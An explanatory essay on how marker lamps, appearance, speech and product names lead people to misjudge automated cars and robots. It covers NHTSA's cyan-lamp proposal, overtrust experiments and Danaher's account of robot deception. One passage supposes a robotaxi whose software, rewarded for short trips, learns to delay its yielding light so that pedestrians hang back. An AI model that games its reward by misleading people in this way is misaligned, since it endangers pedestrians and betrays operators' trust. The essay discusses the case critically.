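NHTSA announced its proposal on 23 October 2026 to amend Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, which sets the lighting requirements for new vehicles in the United States. The Federal Register published the notice three days later as *Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (docket NHTSA-2026-1519). Several accounts give the deadline for comments as 25 November, but Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* gives it as 26 November.

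The lamps would be optional, but carmakers that fitted them would have to follow a fixed layout, which Potter describes in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The front, the rear and each side would have one or two lamps, for a total of four to eight. A single lamp at the front or rear would go on the centreline, and a pair would have to match in height and spacing. Every lamp would be at least 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground. Carmakers could not add other cyan lights along the body, such as a decorative strip.

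A fixed layout helps people recognise the lamps and makes an imitation easier to spot. It also leaves less room for error than the UN draft, for which light strips and roof lamps were still under discussion. But the US lamps could be harder to see by day. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* reports that they could be no brighter than the parking lights, which are meant mainly for the dark.

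NHTSA supports the lamps by citing an international survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted a marker lamp to identify automated vehicles, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). But NHTSA acknowledges that it can't quantify the safety benefit. It expects no extra cost to manufacturers because the lamps are optional.

### What an unlit car means

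If every car that drove itself had to show the lamp, an unlit car would have a human driver unless something had failed. Under a voluntary rule, an unlit car might also be driving itself with lamps that its company had left off. Potter notes that a driverless car without the lamps would still be legal under the US draft. A pedestrian who had learned to look for the lamp could wrongly conclude that somebody in an unlit car was watching the road.

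How often they would be wrong depends on how many cars drive themselves and how many of those have lamps. Let p be the share of passing cars that are driving themselves, and f the share of those that show the lamp. The probability that an unlit car is driving itself is then

p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

| Cars driving themselves | Half of them show the lamp | Nine in ten show the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
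| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |

While automated cars are rare, nearly every car without a lit automation lamp has a human driver, so there is little ambiguity. The ambiguity grows as automated cars become more common. If half of all cars drove themselves and half of those had no lamps, one in three cars without a lit lamp would be driving itself. By then, people would have had years to learn that no lamp means a human driver.

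The figures are averages, and companies are likely to make one decision for a whole fleet. If the largest robotaxi company in a city chose not to use the lamps, most of the city's driverless cars would lack them, though people might recognise the cars by their sensors and paint. A private car with a level 3 system is harder to recognise because it looks like any other car of its model. If a police officer saw someone watching a film in the driver's seat of a private car without a lamp, the officer would have to stop the car to find out whether the person or the system was driving.

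### What people expect to do when they see one

China gave the UN task force a survey of 4,865 people in 26 provinces, dated 16 November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the results, 83.6% supported putting marker lamps on automated cars. Respondents preferred a dedicated lamp to other ways of identifying the cars, and cared most about seeing it from behind. Only 26.1% would accept a higher price for the car.

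In the survey, 72.3% of pedestrians reported hesitating when they see an automated vehicle. Most drivers (64.0%) agreed that they would change lanes to keep away from one, and most cyclists (78.1%) agreed that they would slow down.

These percentages come from people's answers to questions, not from observing them in traffic. With so many respondents, chance would shift the overall percentages by only a point or two, but sample size can't correct for people misjudging their own behaviour. Many respondents may never have encountered an automated car. At the real junction in Harkin and colleagues' study, people set off sooner, not later, in front of the seemingly driverless car.

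The two results needn't conflict, because few people in that study had noticed that the car was automated, and studies tend to find a change in behaviour mainly when participants know about the automation. Anyone who recognised a marker lamp would know that the car was automated, so the lamp could cause the hesitation that people describe in the survey among those who would not have reacted to an unmarked car.

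That could make streets safer or more dangerous, depending on what people do next. A pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb has more time to see whether the car is braking. But if the car has stopped to let them cross and they don't, a driver behind may lose patience and overtake. Changing lanes to avoid a lit car carries its own risk, and on a busy road several drivers could do so one after another. Some of this caution would probably fade as people got used to the lamps. A trial that recorded lane changes around the same car with its lamps on and off would be much more informative than another survey.

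### Taking advantage of a cautious car

Other people might become less careful around a car whose lamps show that it is driving itself. Maxim Vovenko, one of roughly 30 people who had commented on the US proposal by 2 November, warned that drivers who expect an automated car to avoid every collision may exploit it. Land Line reports that he thought they might cut in front of it, force it to yield or brake suddenly just ahead of it.

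Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, made a similar argument about pedestrians in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He treated a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers partly because a driver may be distracted, drunk or aggressive. An automated car will be cautious and law-abiding, so in his model pedestrians can step out with impunity. He expected this to make city streets friendlier to pedestrians, but also to slow automated cars so much that fewer people would want them.

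A simplified version of the game shows what a marker lamp could add. Say that going first is worth b to a pedestrian and that a collision would cost them C. If they believe the car will fail to stop with probability q, they gain by stepping out when

(1 − q) × b > q × C

Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as waiting. Stepping out is then worth the risk only if the pedestrian thinks the chance of the car not stopping is below about 1 in 10,000. A pedestrian who thinks that 1 in 1,000 human drivers wouldn't stop, but only 1 in 100,000 automated cars wouldn't, will wait when a human is driving and go when the car is automated.

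Without lamps, a pedestrian can't tell which cars are automated. If one car in 20 is, the average chance that a car won't stop is still about 1 in 1,050, so the pedestrian waits for all of them. With lamps, the pedestrian steps out in front of cars with the lamp lit and waits for the rest. The lamp changes the pedestrian's behaviour even though it doesn't show whether that car has seen them.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the pedestrian's belief could be badly wrong. No car can stop instantly, and a self-driving car's sensors may not detect someone who steps out from behind a van. A person who has safely forced 50 cars with the lamp lit to stop would have good reason to expect the next one to stop too, and might step out when it was too close. That person would be exploiting the car's caution and relying on it too much at the same time.

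Most respondents to the Chinese survey expected to be more careful, so it gives little sign that people plan to exploit the cars. But people may not admit to bullying a car, and a few drivers or pedestrians would be enough to hold one up repeatedly. Respondents may also be careful because the cars are unfamiliar, and people can exploit them only after learning how the cars react. If so, surveys of people who have rarely encountered the cars would not detect this behavior.

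Robotaxis with large sensors on their roofs are already easy to identify, so lamps would give little new information to anyone who wants to cut in front of them. Lamps would add much more on an ordinary-looking car with a level 3 system. The owner of such a car would pay for lamps that mainly help other people, and more drivers might cut in as a result. Few owners would choose that, and most people in the survey wouldn't accept a higher price. A carmaker has a reason to fit the lamps if, like Mercedes-Benz, it thinks they will help the public accept automated cars. Otherwise, a voluntary rule leaves the decision to the people who benefit least from the lamps.

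A manual switch would let the person in the car turn the lamps off when other road users were taking advantage. But an unlit car, even one fitted with lamps, could then be driven by either a person or a machine. Making the lamps compulsory and automatic would remove that ambiguity, but the owner could no longer hide that the machine was driving. Better information about who is driving therefore puts the people in the car at a disadvantage, which nobody has measured on the road.

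### False marker lamps

A lamp that correctly shows that driver assistance is on can still mislead people outside the car. The "little blue lights" may have come on at the right times, but somebody who saw one could easily conclude that the car was driving itself, when its driver was responsible for everything it did. That person might then excuse a driver who was looking at a phone, or not try to get the attention of a driver who could have stopped.

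If cars using driver assistance showed similar lights, the real lamps could quickly become useless, because driver assistance is far more common than automated driving. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* cites official figures from July 2026 that put level 2 driver assistance in 70.5% of passenger vehicles. Among 10,000 cars on a road, for example, 20 might be driving themselves with their marker lamps lit while 3,000 use driver assistance. If 1% of those 3,000 showed a similar light, there would be 30 false lamps and 20 real ones, so most of the lit cars would not be driving themselves.

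Both the Chinese and US drafts ban the lamps on cars without an automated driving system, which protects the lamps' meaning while real ones are still scarce. The ban is effective against carmakers because they must get a new model certified, or certify it themselves, before they can sell it. Changing the colour alone would be less effective, because most of the earlier Chinese lights were blue and a pedestrian who sees a small lamp on a moving car may not distinguish blue from blue-green.

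Owners could also buy a blue-green lamp and stick it on. The wiring that makes a factory lamp trustworthy would not affect a separate one with its own switch. A driver might do this to use a phone without attracting police attention, or to get more room, since 64.0% of drivers in the Chinese survey said they would move away from an automated car. Drivers would have more reason to fake the lamp as more people came to respect it.

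China's submission to the UN recommends enforcement against unauthorised lamps. Officers would have to tell a false lamp from a real one while the car is moving. A fixed layout would help them spot crude imitations, since a single lamp on the dashboard doesn't match a set of at least four around the car. To detect a good copy, an officer would have to check whether that model has an automated driving system and whether the system was on at the time, neither of which a pedestrian waiting to cross can check.

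## Appearance, speech and names as claims about ability

A robot's body can mislead people about its abilities even when nobody has added a false signal to it. Two lenses in a head suggest that the robot can see whoever is in front of it, a five-fingered hand suggests that it can pick up a cup, and fluent speech suggests that it understands the reply. Any of these may be true, but the lenses could be ornaments on a robot that senses only with a laser scanner at ankle height, and the hand may only be able to wave. A pedestrian might hold up a palm to stop such a robot, not knowing that it can't see the gesture.

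### What people infer from a body and a voice

Anthropomorphic design gives a machine human features or behaviour. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, use the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for human-like cues that make people expect something different from what the robot can do. A face can have this effect, but so can a job title such as "housekeeper" or an expression of pain. When the cue suggests an ability that the robot lacks, Danaher calls it superficial state deception.

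Fluent speech is good evidence of general competence in a person, because human abilities tend to come together. Somebody who speaks fluently can nearly always also see a glass door, recognise a child and get out of the way. A robot's abilities are separate components, so a company can add an excellent voice to a machine that can't detect glass. The voice will still make the machine seem generally competent.

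Research on trust broadly supports this. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites findings that politeness, speech and human-like faces tend to increase people's trust in robots. *Overtrusting robots* argues that human-like robots invite a different kind of trust than a robot arm in a car factory does. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) measured the gap between perceived and actual ability more directly, in two studies that varied a robot's speed and speech. They found that a real improvement in one ability could lead people to see other improvements that didn't exist, and that people sometimes missed a real improvement.

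People can come to overtrust a machine for reasons other than its face. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. For each day, they chose between an exciting trip out of phone contact and a dull drive to check that the cat had been fed. The robot was mostly reliable until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row, and by then people trusted it more and checked less. Their own run of good days affected their trust far more than a demonstration of the robot's skill or other users' reports, which had little or only brief effect.

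Owners can build up that kind of experience, though they may draw the wrong conclusion from it. A bystander who meets a robot for the first time can judge its abilities only by its appearance, its voice and whatever is written on its side.

### The emergency guide robot

In the best-known experiment on misplaced trust in a robot, the robot had its supposed ability written on it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) wanted to know whether people would follow a robot in a fire after watching it get lost.

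The main experiment in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* had 26 participants, recruited at the university and paid $10 each. Nobody told them there would be an emergency. The researchers asked them to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, where they would fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot took an efficient route for 13 people, but for the other 13 it went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one.

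Once a participant was inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot in the smoke, lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed the robot, although the doorway they had come in by was in another direction and had exit signs.

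The researchers then tried worse robots on another 16 people, in groups of five or six. In one variation, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room, blocked by furniture, with no visible way out. Most people in that group still didn't leave the way they had come in. Georgia Tech's account says that all the volunteers followed the robot, but that was true only in the main experiment. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of the 42 people in total followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 used the marked exit. That means only 11 of the 16 people in the extra groups followed it.

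Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people believed that such robots know more about the world than the robots really do. The team also suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either, because every participant met a robot with the same label and much the same body. To show that appearance mattered, the researchers would have needed to compare the robot with a plain box on wheels or a lit arrow on the wall.

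Participants may also have followed the robot for more ordinary reasons. Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides on this work, that few participants noticed the exit sign and that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. Some may never have weighed the robot against the sign. Others may have reasonably guessed that the smoke was part of the study, since a university is unlikely to send volunteers into a real fire, and kept following the robot as the researchers had told them to a few minutes earlier. However, participants said afterwards that they had trusted the robot, and their confusion scores did change.

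The claim that the earlier mistakes made no difference is based on 13 people. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would have about a 5% chance of including no one who refused.

### What later experiments found

In simulations, people trust a robot less after it makes mistakes. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people find their way out of a virtual maze twice, with the option of a robot guide each time. The guide either reached the exit within 30 seconds or performed poorly, taking 90 seconds or leading people to a corner and stopping. Self-reported trust was 53% lower when the robot performed poorly, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to choose the robot again.

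*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports results from a virtual office where a robot either led each person all the way out or pointed them to the next robot. Some people also saw a crowd running the other way. The table shows how many followed the robot's guidance.

| What the person had seen | One robot leads all the way | Robots point the way in relay |
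|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led, a mistake alone reduced the number of people who followed it, and a crowd alone reduced it by more. With both, hardly anyone followed the robot. There was no crowd in the 2016 building, so participants could not compare the robot's judgement with anyone else's.

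Physical experiments have given higher figures. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people who weren't expecting it, and a robot offered to lead them to a more distant, less familiar exit. Overall, 95% followed. This repeats the finding that people follow a guide robot in a real corridor, but it doesn't show that they will follow one they have just seen fail. By contrast, Wagner reports that a robot tested by Boukas and colleagues (2015) persuaded only about 12% of evacuees. He also says his own laboratory's attempts to check its simulations with physical experiments had "mixed results".

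There is fairly good evidence that people will follow a robot in a building, but little evidence that they will ignore its mistakes. The rate at which people follow seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

People may also trust a robot when there is no emergency. Wagner's slides describe a study by Booth and colleagues (2017) in which a robot waited outside a secure university building. Students there had recently received a security warning and didn't know they were in an experiment. About 80% opened the door when the robot had an excuse for coming in. Fifteen people later said they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. They had no way to check whom the robot was working for, but a plausible errand seems to have been enough to get it inside.

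### When a person is working the robot

Participants in the 2016 experiment were also wrong about who was guiding them, because a hidden researcher was controlling the robot. Robotics researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, and often use it to study reactions to abilities they haven't built yet. It is more troublesome when a company uses it to demonstrate a product.

In October 2024, Tesla showed its Optimus humanoid robots at a film studio near Los Angeles, where they walked among the guests, served drinks, played games and chatted. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Tesla employees elsewhere had overseen many of these interactions, although the robots walked using their own software. Elon Musk's presentation didn't mention the human operators. In videos from the party, the voice from one robot said that a human was assisting it, while the voice from another wouldn't say how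 much was AI.

At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Many viewers thought the gesture looked like someone taking off a virtual-reality headset. The video can't establish whether a remote operator was doing this, but if so, the gesture was a cue in the strict sense, because it revealed the operator unintentionally.

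Companies selling home robots have been more open about remote operation, though mainly with their customers. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and advertised that a staff member could remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, a person wearing a headset controlled everything she saw it do. According to 1X, owners choose when an operator may connect and can put parts of the home off limits.

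A visitor to that home hasn't agreed to any of this and may not know about it. Someone who watches NEO load a dishwasher may conclude that the software can handle glass, and then trust it to carry a hot pan past a toddler when no operator is connected. A visitor who doesn't know about the operator may also talk freely in front of NEO while a stranger watches and perhaps listens. Unlike the concealed camera on Danaher's robot, NEO's cameras can mislead even when they point exactly where they seem to, because the visitor doesn't know that a person is watching through them.

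People tend to assume that a humanoid is running on its own software, so a lamp could help by showing when a person is operating it or looking through its cameras. This is the opposite of the marker lamp on a car, which shows when software is driving. A single lamp would still oversimplify a case like the Tesla party, where software handled the walking and people handled much of the rest. An unlit lamp could also reassure people too much, since the robot might still be recording.

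### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A product's name can suggest an ability before anyone has seen the product work. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. Ullrich and colleagues describe a driver in China who crashed into a parked car while not paying attention. He believed from Tesla's promotion that he had bought a self-driving car. Other customers there described salespeople taking their hands off the wheel to show what Autopilot could do.

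In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and over a claim on its website that the car could make trips without any action by the person in the driving seat. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. By then Tesla had added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". The judge had recommended suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave it time to comply. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and would not face suspension. Tesla went to court the same month to overturn the finding.

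The case was about what buyers believe. A pedestrian who has heard that a car has "Full Self-Driving" could make the same mistake, and is less likely than the buyer to have seen the small print.

### Showing what a robot can't do

People often don't notice that a robot is failing. While preparing their maze, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tried out several kinds of bad guidance and had to drop four for this reason. One robot searched the whole building except where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall just short of the goal, but participants didn't realise it was hitting the wall, so they didn't know it had failed.

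Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements to show an observer what a robot is trying to do and why it can't do it. Suppose a robot grips a cup that is too heavy to lift. If it simply stops, an observer might think it is out of power, waiting for permission or doing what it was supposed to do. In their method, the hand stays on the cup while the rest of the arm imitates the movement the hand would have made. The elbow rises, and the robot appears to strain.

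Their software chooses this movement by scoring each of three points on the robot, the elbow, the shoulder and the base:

score = |m| × |g| × (cos θ)^k

Here m is the movement of that point, g is the movement the hand would have made if the task had succeeded, and θ is the angle between them. The software looks for a smooth movement with a high total score that leaves the hand in place and avoids collisions. A larger k gives more weight to moving in the right direction and less to moving a long way. For example, an elbow could rise 10 centimetres straight up, or move 14 centimetres at 45 degrees to the vertical. With k = 1 the two score almost the same, 10 and 9.9 (leaving out |g|, which is the same for both). With k = 3 the slanting movement scores 4.9, so the robot lifts its elbow straight up. Kwon and colleagues used k = 3 in their experiments because they found that k = 1 made the arm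 twist too much when lifting.

Two preliminary studies, each with 60 people, helped the researchers choose the presentation. Viewers found the movement clearest when the robot made the attempt quickly, returned more slowly and did this three times.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup, pushing a shelf that wouldn't move or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements. The others saw the best existing automatic method, in which the robot backed away and repeated the failed action three times. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the new movements put the right one first, compared with 60% of the others. The gain was greatest for pushing the shelf, because a hand resting on a shelf could be doing many things, whereas a hand around a cup is probably going to lift it.

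The reason for the failure was harder to convey. Among five possible causes, the correct one ranked 1.98 on average with the new movements and 3.02 without them. The researchers also accepted one of the alternatives, that the robot wasn't strong enough, as a reasonable reading, so an average rank near second isn't a bad result.

Participants rated the straining robot as more trustworthy and a better teammate than the other, although neither had managed the task. A robot that makes its failures obvious deserves more trust in one respect, because people can tell when to step in. But participants also found the straining robot more like an animated character, and some of the extra trust may have come from its apparent effort. If so, an acted struggle could create a new false impression while correcting the original one.

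The method has a narrower use than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to tasks in which the hand can't move something any further. Kwon and colleagues point out that it can't express a failure to grasp an object or a failure of perception. Failures of perception are often what matter most to a bystander. A robot that hasn't detected a person has no failed attempt to act out, because its software has registered no error.

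### Telling people about the limits

A robot could instead state its limits in words. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to recognise when people expect them to do something they can't, and say so. Results for general warnings have been discouraging so far. In an experiment with simulated life-or-death decisions, described in UC Merced's *Study* (2024), researchers told people that a robot had limited abilities and that its advice could be wrong. The advice was random, yet about two-thirds of people still let the robot change their minds when it disagreed with them.

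The timing of a robot's message may affect how much people trust it. Wagner's slides describe virtual evacuations in which a robot that had taken a roundabout route displayed a message such as an apology, a promise to do better or a claim to have fixed its camera. In one comparison, trust was about 23% when the message came straight after the mistake and 70% when it came as the person was choosing an exit. This suggests that a warning would also work best at the moment of decision, but these messages were meant to win trust back, and no experiment here tested a warning. The result also shows that a few words can restore confidence in a robot that is no better than before. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that people in a simulation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of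 a crowd if it gave them an explanation.

A machine can also show its limits continuously, like the cars in *Uncertainty on Display* that showed their level of confidence. But software can be wrong even when its confidence level is high, and the display would then make things worse.

### The case for human-like form

Some researchers recommend leaving out human features because they raise expectations. The objection is that people already know how to read a human body, and a machine they can't read is dangerous too.

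Wagner's group found support for this when it designed its guide robot. The group compared fixed signs, changing signs and gesturing arms in tests with simulations, videos and real robots, involving 368 participants. The robot's movement alone was not enough to give directions. A changing sign worked very well close up, a pair of arms made the instructions easy to understand, and the best design had both. Kwon and colleagues' straining arm probably benefits from a similar familiarity, since viewers know what it looks like when a person tries to lift something too heavy.

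This is an argument for features whose appearance matches their use, such as an arm that points to give directions. Painted eyes only make the robot seem more capable. Even useful arms can mislead an evacuee, who might expect the robot to hold a door or help somebody up. A partly human body can also confuse people, as the two-armed robot HERB did when they tried to predict how it would reach for a bottle.

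The choice is harder for emergency robots because they have to be persuasive. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation, and Wagner argues that a guide robot should act as an authority figure so that people will leave. But an authoritative manner makes people more likely to follow directions, whether right or wrong. Suppose it raises the share who follow from 60% to 95%. Among 1,000 people, a robot whose directions are right 98% of the time would lead 343 more to safety and 7 more into danger. If it were right only 70% of the time, the figures would be 245 and 105. Some people in both groups would have found a way out by themselves.

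Nobody has a good estimate of how much of that increase a human-like body would provide. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) lists the robot's anthropomorphism among the factors whose effect on evacuees is still speculative, so the evidence for the arms is currently better than the evidence for the face.

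## When a false signal is deception, and when it is wrong

An emergency guide robot with an authoritative manner may lead people to overestimate how much information it has about the building. Its designers may have intended this, or may only have wanted people to evacuate. Researchers disagree about whether the designers' intent determines if this is deception. Those who agree that it is deception may still disagree about whether it is wrong, since it could help get people out of a fire.

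### Does somebody have to intend the false belief?

*RoboLeaks*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, combines several scholars' definitions of deception into one that requires a deliberate, strategic act. The act must aim to give somebody a false picture of reality, without warning, in order to manipulate what they believe or intend. By this definition, it isn't deception if a loose wire turns on a car's yielding light, even if people walk out in front of the car as a result.

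Biologists need a wider definition, because a camouflaged grasshopper has no plan to mislead birds. Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* uses one from Bond and Robinson, who define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. This definition also covers machines that nobody taught to mislead. In an experiment by Floreano and colleagues (2007), robots evolved their own signals. When the robots in a colony were genetically dissimilar and selection favoured individuals over whole colonies, they came to signal that they were near food when they weren't.

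Other researchers define deception by its effect on the person who is misled. For Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), that effect is enough, whether or not anybody intended it. Sætra also defines deception this way, according to Esposito and colleagues. He calls it full deception when someone believes that a robot is a person or an animal, and partial deception when they know it is a machine but still react to it as if it were alive.

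The three approaches classify the same events differently, as four invented cases show.

| Is this deception? | If somebody must intend the false belief | If the false signal must tend to benefit its sender | If the false belief is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault turns on the yielding light of a car that keeps going | No | No | Yes |
| A car's software learns by trial and error that a false light shortens its trips | No | Yes | Yes |
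| A company hides a camera so that people will relax in front of its robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An operator shows a false warning that helps only the pedestrian | Yes | No | Yes |

If causing a false belief is enough for deception, the loose wire counts as deception just as the hidden camera does. Requiring intention avoids this, but then there is no deception when software learns to mislead by itself. A definition based on the sender's benefit excludes lies told for the listener's good, although Wagner and Arkin themselves suggest that a rescue robot may need to deceive a panicking victim.

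A pedestrian needs protection in all four cases. Intention matters more for deciding whom to blame, so the working definition of a deceptive signal keeps it.

### Whose intention counts

A robot's signals depend on the designer who gives it eyes, the operator who chooses its settings, and the software that may determine when it signals. Under Danaher's definition, which allows for all three, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates what people normally expect of such signals, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or a third party.

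He builds on work by Isaac and Bridewell (2017) on deceptive speech, which doesn't have to be false. They count paltering as deceptive, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. If a passer-by asked a delivery robot whether it was filming and it replied that it was bringing someone's lunch, it would be paltering.

Danaher thinks it reasonable to say that a robot has goals, since even a simple algorithm works towards an output. A sophisticated robot might learn to deceive to achieve some other goal, but he thinks the ulterior goal will more often belong to the people who designed or made the robot. He therefore recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for another man to send.

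A misleading signal can become deceptive over time. Suppose developers reward a robotaxi's software for short trips, and it learns to delay the car's yielding light, which makes pedestrians hang back and lets the car pass first. At first nobody intends this. The signal becomes deceptive if the operator's staff notice the pattern and leave it alone because trips are faster, since they have then chosen to let pedestrians keep forming a false belief.

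Responsibility for a misleading signal can also be divided among several parties, none of whom plans to deceive. One team gives a hotel robot moving eyes to make it look friendly, another adds a wide-angle camera for navigation, and the hotel switches on continuous recording. Guests who see the eyes turn away may think the robot has stopped watching them. None of the three intended this, but the hotel could easily correct the false impression and has the clearest duty to do so once it knows.

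### Danaher's argument about robots that pretend

Danaher sorts robotic deception by what the false signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. He thinks the rules for people who lie should also apply to this kind of deception. Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, and hidden state deception conceals one that it has.

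Critics such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle object strongly to robots that seem to care about people, because she holds that simulated feeling is never feeling. Danaher argues that this second kind, the superficial one, usually isn't deception at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can observe another being's inner states directly, so behaviour is the best evidence of them.
2. No other evidence, such as what the being is made of or whether it has a brain, outweighs behaviour that is consistent and complete.
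3. If a robot consistently and completely behaves as though it has some capacity or feeling, people are therefore justified in treating it as real when they decide how to act towards the robot.
4. So a sign of feeling or ability is not deceptive merely because a robot displays it.

For the second premise, he asks the reader to imagine learning that somebody who behaves like any other adult lacks much of the usual brain tissue, as some people with hydrocephalus do. We wouldn't dismiss that person's feelings. He calls the third premise ethical behaviourism, a claim about evidence that leaves open what minds are.

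Danaher accepts that appearances can give a wrong impression. Someone who wonders whether a robot with painted eyes can see should look for more behaviour, for example by asking it to describe their clothes or checking whether its gaze follows them. If it fails, people can tell from its incomplete or inconsistent behaviour that the eyes were not a sign of sight.

One published objection is that Danaher's argument makes superficial state deception impossible to identify. To show that a robot only appears to have a capacity, we have to compare the appearance with something else, and the argument seems to rule out everything else. Danaher's tests of consistency and completeness offer a partial reply, since they expose a careless fake, though not a flawless one. Danaher would say that a flawless performance gives us every reason to believe in the capacity, but his critics think this removes the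 problem only by definition.

His first premise is more convincing for love or pain than for the abilities that matter most on a pavement. A manufacturer can check whether its robot detects a raised hand by inspecting the sensors and testing the software, without resolving any question about other minds. That evidence should outweigh how attentively the robot turns its head. A bystander also has no time to ask the robot about their clothes. Even if Danaher is right about companions that people live with for years, a delivery robot's ornamental eyes can mislead a passer-by, and a company that fitted them for that purpose would be deceiving people.

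Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel defend human-like cues differently. As Danaher reports, they argue that such cues set off emotional reactions directly, without any false belief, and help people and robots coordinate. This may be true when someone smiles back at a robot. But someone who steps in front of a robot because they think it has seen them is acting on a belief, which may be false.

### Why he calls hidden abilities a betrayal

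Danaher judges robots that conceal what they can do much more harshly. He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as buying something from a stranger, from thick ones, such as family and friendship. Thick relations rest on shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty. Betraying someone means giving them good reason to rethink what such a relation meant.

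The rest of the argument concerns robots marketed as companions or carers, with which people can build a thick relation. A companion that conceals an ability and uses it against its user's interests undermines that relation. It therefore betrays the user, which is worse than ordinary snooping and harder to excuse by appealing to other benefits.

The first step depends on the earlier argument, because if a robot's friendliness were always fake, there would be no real relation to betray. Danaher notes the irony that hidden deception is especially wrong only if superficial signals are, by themselves, honest. According to Esposito and colleagues, Sætra criticises the distinction between superficial and hidden deception because people infer hidden states from superficial cues. For example, when a robot turns its eyes away, people infer that it isn't recording.

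Treating deception as betrayal also does little to protect bystanders. Danaher expects some machines, including autonomous vehicles, to remain in thin relations with people, where contracts and user agreements set most of the duties. A pedestrian has no contract with a robotaxi company. Worse, Danaher accepts that loyalty may sometimes require deceiving outsiders, as when a father covers for a son who has vandalised something. A home robot with this kind of loyalty might mislead a visitor on its owner's behalf. Visitors and pedestrians need a duty that doesn't depend on friendship or a contract, such as the ordinary duty not to trick strangers in ways that may harm them.

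### Machines that record while doing another job

The example of the robot that looks away while filming comes from *Averting Robot Eyes*, a law review article by Kaminski and colleagues (2017). Leong and Selinger (2019) developed the idea into a detailed classification of misleading human-like cues. Danaher explains that Leong and Selinger worry people respond to such cues automatically and so fail to protect themselves. People know what averted eyes mean on a person, but a robot may have other cameras or sense infrared light, which is invisible to people.

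Most recording machines mislead people without any trick, because their main job draws attention away from the recording. People see a vacuum cleaner and think about cleaning the floor. Rosero and colleagues cite an *MIT Technology Review* report about Roomba J7 robot vacuums on which iRobot, the manufacturer, was testing new software in people's homes. The robots captured images of young children and of people using the toilet. Contractors labelled the images as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. The company confirmed that the images came from people who had agreed to the recording.

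Agreeing to a user licence might settle whether the person who signed it was deceived, though few people would expect strangers to look at pictures of them in the bathroom. A guest who never saw the licence could still have been deceived, as could a visitor to a home with a remotely operated robot.

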